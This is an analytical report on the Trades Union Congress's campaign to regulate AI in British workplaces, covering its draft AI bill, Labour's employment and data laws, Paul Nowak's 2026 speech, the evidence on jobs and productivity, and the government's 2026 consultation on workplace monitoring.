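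The first result directly supports clause 15. It is less relevant to clause 39, because the statement mentions staff but not unions. The other results match the bill less closely. People who oppose AI making decisions to fire staff may accept a manager using it for advice, but the bill treats both uses alike and prohibits neither. The public was apparently ready for a stricter rule on dismissal than the TUC had proposed.

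### The lawyers' objections

Most of the detailed criticism came from law firms that advise employers, and it was fairly mild. CMS's *Is the UK’s “pro-innovation” approach to AI regulation sustainable?* remarked on how broadly the bill defines "high-risk". This is a good point because, according to the notes, any tool with the potential to discriminate counts, which covers almost any tool that helps to choose between people. Schedule 2 also includes assessments of workers' "interests" and "attitude". The drafters answer that an employer can prove that a decision is not high-risk, and that ministers can issue guidance on how to do so. They suggest the guidance might cover routine decisions under close human control, or processes agreed with a union. Until it appeared, a cautious employer would have to treat nearly everything as high-risk.

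CMS also expected a "substantial (and human) administrative burden". To limit this, the bill would let ministers exempt firms with fewer than ten employees from the risk assessment, direct consultation, the register and several other duties (clause 46), though not from the dismissal or discrimination rules. It would also let developers test new systems in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial during which specified parts of the law do not apply (clause 45). A firm with 15 staff would get no exemption, though it might get simpler guidance. Neither the bill nor its notes estimate the cost of compliance, which is a weakness in the campaign because its main dispute with ministers was about burdens on business.

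Another problem is that the bill's risk assessment overlaps with existing law. Reed Smith's *AI in the workplace* advised employers that the UK GDPR already required them to assess the risks of their AI systems. That is true of high-risk uses of personal data, and an employer could reasonably ask why it needs two assessments. The drafters present theirs as an extension of checks that many employers already make. It does cover safety and equality in more detail, and staff get to see it. But the bill has no clause allowing one document to satisfy both laws, which would have been an easy way to save work.

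The right to disconnect drew the most pointed comments. Clause 31 would stop employers from requiring employees to answer messages or work outside their normal hours, except in an emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement. It applies whether or not the employer uses AI. CMS called its inclusion "slightly incongruous", and Reed Smith, which thought the bill unlikely to pass as drafted, noted that Labour's planned "right to switch off" did not go as far. The TUC had already argued that the right protects people from work that AI has made more intense, and CMS conceded that technology had blurred the line between work and private time. Even so, the clause reads like a separate campaign. Prospect's *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024) welcomed it as something the union had long sought. The clause also gave opponents of the bill a reason to object that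 had nothing to do with AI.

The draft bill is unfinished, although the TUC called it "ready to go" and suggested that it could reach the statute book swiftly. Several caps on compensation appear only as "£xx". Clause 39 gives three different sections the same number, and its complaints provision refers to the wrong sections, so a union trying to enforce its right to consultation would be directed to existing rules about redundancies and business transfers. Parliamentary drafters could correct these problems quickly, but ministers would need to decide on the breadth of "high-risk" and the cost to employers.

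## Nowak's demands on the Labour government, 2024 to 2026

Labour inherited these questions when it won the general election of July 2024. It had already addressed one of them in its Plan to Make Work Pay, a programme of employment reform. The plan promised that employers' proposals to introduce surveillance technology would "at a minimum" be subject to consultation and negotiation with trade unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union, "with a view to agreement". The TUC's *Make Work Pay*, sent to ministers in September 2026, quotes the promise at length. By then, ministers had still not said how, or whether, they would keep it.

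### Labour's two laws

The Employment Rights Act 2025 put much of the plan into law. Nowak (2026), in *TUC Congress 2026*, called it "the biggest upgrade to workers' rights in a generation". But *Workplace surveillance technologies*, a guide for employers by the law firm Osborne Clarke, confirms that the Act does not cover surveillance. Ministers also did not use the Act to enact the TUC's draft bill.

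The Act does help some people managed by software. From January 2027 it cuts the qualifying period for unfair dismissal from two years to six months. Leah, the warehouse picker with eight months' service, could then bring an ordinary claim. But her employer would not have to prove that it had relied on the software fairly, which the TUC's bill would require.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went against the TUC's position by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which generally banned solely automated decisions with serious effects. Employers may now usually make such decisions if they provide safeguards. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on monitoring at work, explains that employers must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that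 use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Conservatives had proposed largely the same change in 2023, when Kate Bell accused them of watering down protections. Labour did drop the Conservative plan to cut back data protection impact assessments. Like Article 22, the new rules do not cover decisions in which a manager plays a meaningful part.

### Nowak's speech at Blyth

Nowak (2026) set out his current position on 6 February 2026 at a conference in Blyth, a Northumberland port that lost much of its industry in the last century. A large data centre complex is now under way in Blyth, which is part of one of the government's AI Growth Zones. He argued that AI could destroy jobs, deskill a generation and deepen inequality, but could also raise productivity, free people to be more creative and pay for public goods. He said the outcome would depend on political choices, and he did not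 want a repeat of the "social and economic destruction" of the 1980s.

Nowak's programme was "Intervention, Investment, Involvement". The state would regulate AI and use its contracts to secure good jobs. It would also spend more on retraining, perhaps through a universal learning allowance for people who are out of work or changing jobs. Workers and unions would help decide how employers use the technology. Nowak also called for a "just transition", a term from climate policy for supporting people when a necessary change threatens their jobs. His options included a redeployment programme, temporary job subsidies and stronger unemployment insurance. He gave no costs for them, but he doubted that the present tax system could capture the digital dividend.

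Some of Nowak's claims were stronger than the TUC's own published evidence. He said that the "vast majority" wanted unions to have at least an equal say with business on new technology. In a Survation poll of 2,605 adults that the TUC published with its strategy in August 2025, 50 per cent wanted workers and unions to have an equal say and 17 per cent were opposed. He also said that four in ten bosses reported that AI was allowing them to cut jobs. The nearest figure in the strategy comes from a World Economic Forum survey, in which 40 per cent of employers intended to cut jobs by 2030.

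Nowak said nothing about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the subject of the Bletchley Park summit. He described getting AI right as "not solely - or even mainly - a technical challenge" and as a matter of managing change fairly. That view is sensible for scheduling software but much less convincing for systems that might escape their developers' control, since consultation would not help if nobody knew how to control them.

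Nowak spoke more favourably of Labour than of its predecessors. He welcomed a new Future of Work Unit in the science and technology department, in which unions and the Confederation of British Industry take part. Neither had been invited to the Bletchley Park summit. The unit gives unions regular access to officials, which Nowak had demanded in 2024, but it gives workers no new rights.

### The 2025 strategy

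Much of the speech came from the TUC's *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025). The strategy has five parts, and the TUC makes several demands in each. For example:

- On innovation, ministers should require public research funders, such as UK Research and Innovation, to involve unions in planning and funding technologies that affect work.
- In public services, government should develop AI systems in-house by default and buy them only where it lacks the capacity.
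- To secure a digital dividend, directors elected by the workforce should fill a third of the board seats at companies with more than 250 staff.
- On regulation, Parliament should enact the provisions of the TUC's AI bill.
- To support workers during change, government should write an AI workforce plan for every sector in its industrial strategy.

The draft bill is one part of a much larger programme, some of which would affect AI only indirectly. Workers on boards, wealth taxes and sector-wide bargaining are long-standing union aims. The TUC links them to AI because it believes rights over individual decisions would not stop the gains from going mainly to shareholders. It also wants the law on union recognition to extend compulsory bargaining to new technology. At present, an employer that must recognise a union under the statutory procedure has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

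The TUC supports its argument on public services with a case from the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for publicly funded work. In 2016, without consulting its case workers, the agency introduced an automated system to assess barristers' claims. The system got 19 per cent of claims wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the case workers, and a representative of the civil service union PCS helped expose the problem. This is one case, and the system was much older than today's AI, but it shows the kind of mistake that staff can spot and a purchasing department may miss.

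In November 2026 the TUC applied the same argument to health data. In *We're calling for an NHS-led alternative to Palantir* (2026), it urged ministers to put the health service back in control of its own technology, in place of Palantir, the American company that supplies its national data platform.

On 28 September 2026 the Chancellor agreed to one of the strategy's proposals, restoring the Union Learning Fund, which had paid for training through unions until the Conservatives scrapped it. The TUC (2026) said that funding would return to the level it would have been at without the cut. The fund supports workplace learning in general, so its return advances the TUC's skills policy more than its campaign on AI.

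The strategy mentions the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, only to ask that unions inform its research on work and economic disruption. Like Nowak, the TUC shows little interest in the risks the institute was founded to study.

### The evidence on jobs and productivity

*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC's 2026 evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee, describes AI adoption as "broad but shallow". It argues that the promised productivity gains have yet to appear, largely because employers exclude workers from decisions about the technology. It also warns of fewer junior jobs, more intense work and a falling share of income going to workers. The evidence for these claims varies in strength.

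The claim about junior jobs has reasonable support. A 2025 study by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found that British firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average, and junior posts by 5.8 per cent. Average pay in those firms rose by more than £1,300. The TUC takes this as a sign that AI can raise the wages of existing staff. However, average pay also rises when a firm employs fewer juniors, even if nobody gets a raise. The effect of AI is also difficult to separate from other pressures on hiring at the time.

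More recent research makes it harder to predict which jobs will go. Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla argued in 2026 that exposure to AI does not by itself predict job losses. A worker may become more valuable when AI takes over a complementary task, and cheaper output may attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed. Jobs with only a few core tasks, such as driving a lorry or working in a warehouse, are the easiest to automate. The TUC told MPs about this research even though it complicates the campaign's warnings. The TUC also accepted that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed.

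The TUC's argument about productivity is weaker. It cited a 2025 experiment by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. But METR tested only 16 developers, who used early-2025 tools on projects they knew well. In February 2026 METR reported that newer tools were probably speeding developers up more, though it considered its new data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Coding models have improved a great deal since then. The 19 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest, and the TUC should have told the committee how old the tools were.

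Its other main source on this point was a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic, in which coders using AI were no more productive and did 17 per cent worse on a measure of skill. That is a good reason to worry about training. But the participants were learning an unfamiliar programming library, so the result is weak evidence about the output of people who already know their tools.

The TUC's evidence also includes signs of the gains it said were missing. It cited University of California research on an American technology company, where staff with AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked across more hours of the day. The TUC accepted that this study showed productivity gains. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that transcription tools saved them time, though they also had to check the notes for errors. In both cases there were gains, but the time saved went into more work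 and workers remained responsible for the software's mistakes. This supports the demand for a digital dividend better than the claim that there is not yet much to share.

A Microsoft report the TUC quoted found that involving workers in the design of AI raises productivity and satisfaction. That makes consultation worthwhile, but the TUC did not show that excluding workers is the main reason for disappointing productivity. Poor software, a lack of training and the time it takes to reorganise a business could matter just as much.

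Some evidence supports the warning about labour's share of income. The TUC cited a March 2026 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, which found that labour's share had fallen in European regions with more AI patents. But patents show where people invent AI, which may not be where employers use it. In the same month, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, said only that advanced technologies could lower the share.

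The TUC told the committee that a "rapid collapse" in employment was unlikely, as it had in its 2025 strategy. The studies it cited mostly concern earlier, weaker models, so they offer limited reassurance about the next few years. The TUC had recognised this problem in 2025, when it described current AI as the least capable there would ever be and asked ministers to plan for several scenarios.

### The consultation on workplace monitoring

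On 8 July 2026 the government opened its consultation on what it called workplace monitoring technologies, meaning digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers, or make decisions from it, with or without AI. It cited a 2025 survey in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in a different survey for the Information Commissioner's Office in 2023. The government acknowledged that estimates of monitoring ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

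Ministers offered three options and said they had no settled preference. They might also do nothing if the evidence did not show a clear problem.

Option C, the weakest, is non-statutory guidance with case studies and checklists. It would be quick to update and cheap for employers, but those who ignored it would face no penalty.

Under option A, ministers would issue a statutory code of practice. A worker could not sue an employer simply for breaking the code, but a tribunal that upheld another claim, such as unfair dismissal, could raise the compensation by up to 25 per cent if the employer had unreasonably ignored the code. Leah would therefore have to lose her job and win her case before the code brought her any money. People without employee status would benefit less, since they can bring fewer kinds of claim.

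Option B is a legal duty on employers to consult and negotiate before they introduce monitoring technology or change it significantly. Ministers described two versions. In the lighter one, the employer gives information, listens to comments and records how it took them into account. The stronger one sets minimum periods and requires negotiation with a view to agreement, and only this version would clearly keep Labour's promise. Employment tribunals would enforce the duty.

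The TUC responded on 28 September, welcoming the consultation and calling consultation and negotiation a "prerequisite" for fair and effective use of technology. It supported this with a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70 per cent of whom had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is old and covers only union members, so it cannot show how well employers in general consult their staff.

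The Communication Workers Union (CWU) strongly supported option B, with a code only as a supplement, according to the CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). The union wanted consultation to begin before an employer had decided what to buy. It also warned members that ministers might not choose option B "in the face of likely business opposition". In early December, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) reported that the matter was still under consideration.

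### How option B compares with the TUC's bill

The stronger version of option B looks much like the bill's duty to consult unions. Both are modelled on collective redundancy law, involve elected representatives where there is no union, and would normally let the employer go ahead if talks failed. But ministers also asked whether employers should need agreement in specified high-risk cases, which would give unions a veto that the TUC had not put in its own bill.

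The two proposals cover different technology. Option B would apply to a keystroke logger or a camera that uses no AI, but the bill would not. The bill would apply to AI that sifts job applicants or sets shifts from forecasts of customer numbers. Option B might not cover either use, because applicants are not yet workers and customer numbers can be forecast without information about staff.

The larger difference is in individual rights. Option B would let Leah's union challenge the scoring system before it came into use. It would not give Leah an explanation of her warnings, a human reconsideration or a special claim for unfair dismissal, and it would not make her employer disprove discrimination. Even the strongest option would therefore enact only one part of the bill, though an important one for a union.

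The TUC's bill also can't be given all the credit for option B. According to the CWU Eastern No5 Branch, before the 2024 election the CWU had raised surveillance in Labour's National Policy Forum, where the party and its affiliated unions discuss policy. The bill gave ministers a worked example of a duty to consult, but the promise may well have come from the unions inside the party.

### The employers' case and the race to adopt AI

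The British Retail Consortium (BRC), the retailers' trade body, was wary of option B. Its *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* calls the option the most burdensome for employers and says nobody knows what would trigger the duty, since these tools change so quickly. The unclear trigger is the employers' best point, because a redundancy is a single event, but a company may test monitoring software in one depot, extend it to ten and then receive a new scoring feature in a routine update. Requiring negotiation at every step would keep managers and union representatives negotiating almost constantly, but requiring it at none would let an employer install a harmless system and make it intrusive later.

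Ministers could limit the duty to high-risk tools and significant changes in a system's purpose. The TUC's bill takes the simpler approach of requiring new consultation every year, which would catch gradual changes but add work even when nothing had changed. Small firms without a personnel department would find either approach harder, as the government acknowledged.

The BRC also acknowledged that the alternative, guidance, would give "rogue employers" little incentive to change. It reported that ministers had first planned to present option A as their lead proposal, which suggests that they were leaning towards a code before they declared themselves neutral.

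The government's wish for speed underlies the argument about paperwork. According to the UK government, the Chancellor wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7 group of large rich economies. Ministers worried that a duty to negotiate might delay useful technology, but they also thought early discussion could find faults, build trust and prevent disputes. They did not estimate the size of either effect.

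The unions' best reply to the target is that adoption is a poor measure of success. In its committee evidence, the TUC cited research by the consultancy BCG, which found that how much staff used AI tools had limited bearing on the quality or productivity of their work. A company could meet the government's aim by buying software that its staff use badly. Consultation might slow the purchase but improve the result. Neither side has good British evidence on how often that happens.

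### The 2026 Congress

The TUC met in Brighton in September 2026 for its first Congress since Andy Burnham became prime minister. Delegates unanimously passed Composite 13, a motion on AI at work that combined proposals from several unions. The motion bound the TUC, and its title includes the phrase "a just transition through worker voice", which covers the two main ideas in Nowak's Blyth speech.

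Some unions are more pessimistic than Nowak about AI. The CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026) describes an inquiry by the CWU's technology workers, with proposals that build on Composite 13. It warns of a world of work "made worse in every way by AI", whereas Nowak spoke in Blyth of the technology's opportunities. The CWU launched the inquiry at the Labour Party conference, where it also moved the only motion on AI.

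Congress also voted unanimously to campaign for a second employment rights bill. *Unions back motion calling for second Employment Rights Bill* (Green, 2026) reported that the bill should introduce genuine sectoral collective bargaining, strengthen rights for all workers and close remaining gaps in protection. Green's account of the motion does not mention AI, but option B would need an Act of Parliament, and a second employment bill would be an obvious place to put it.
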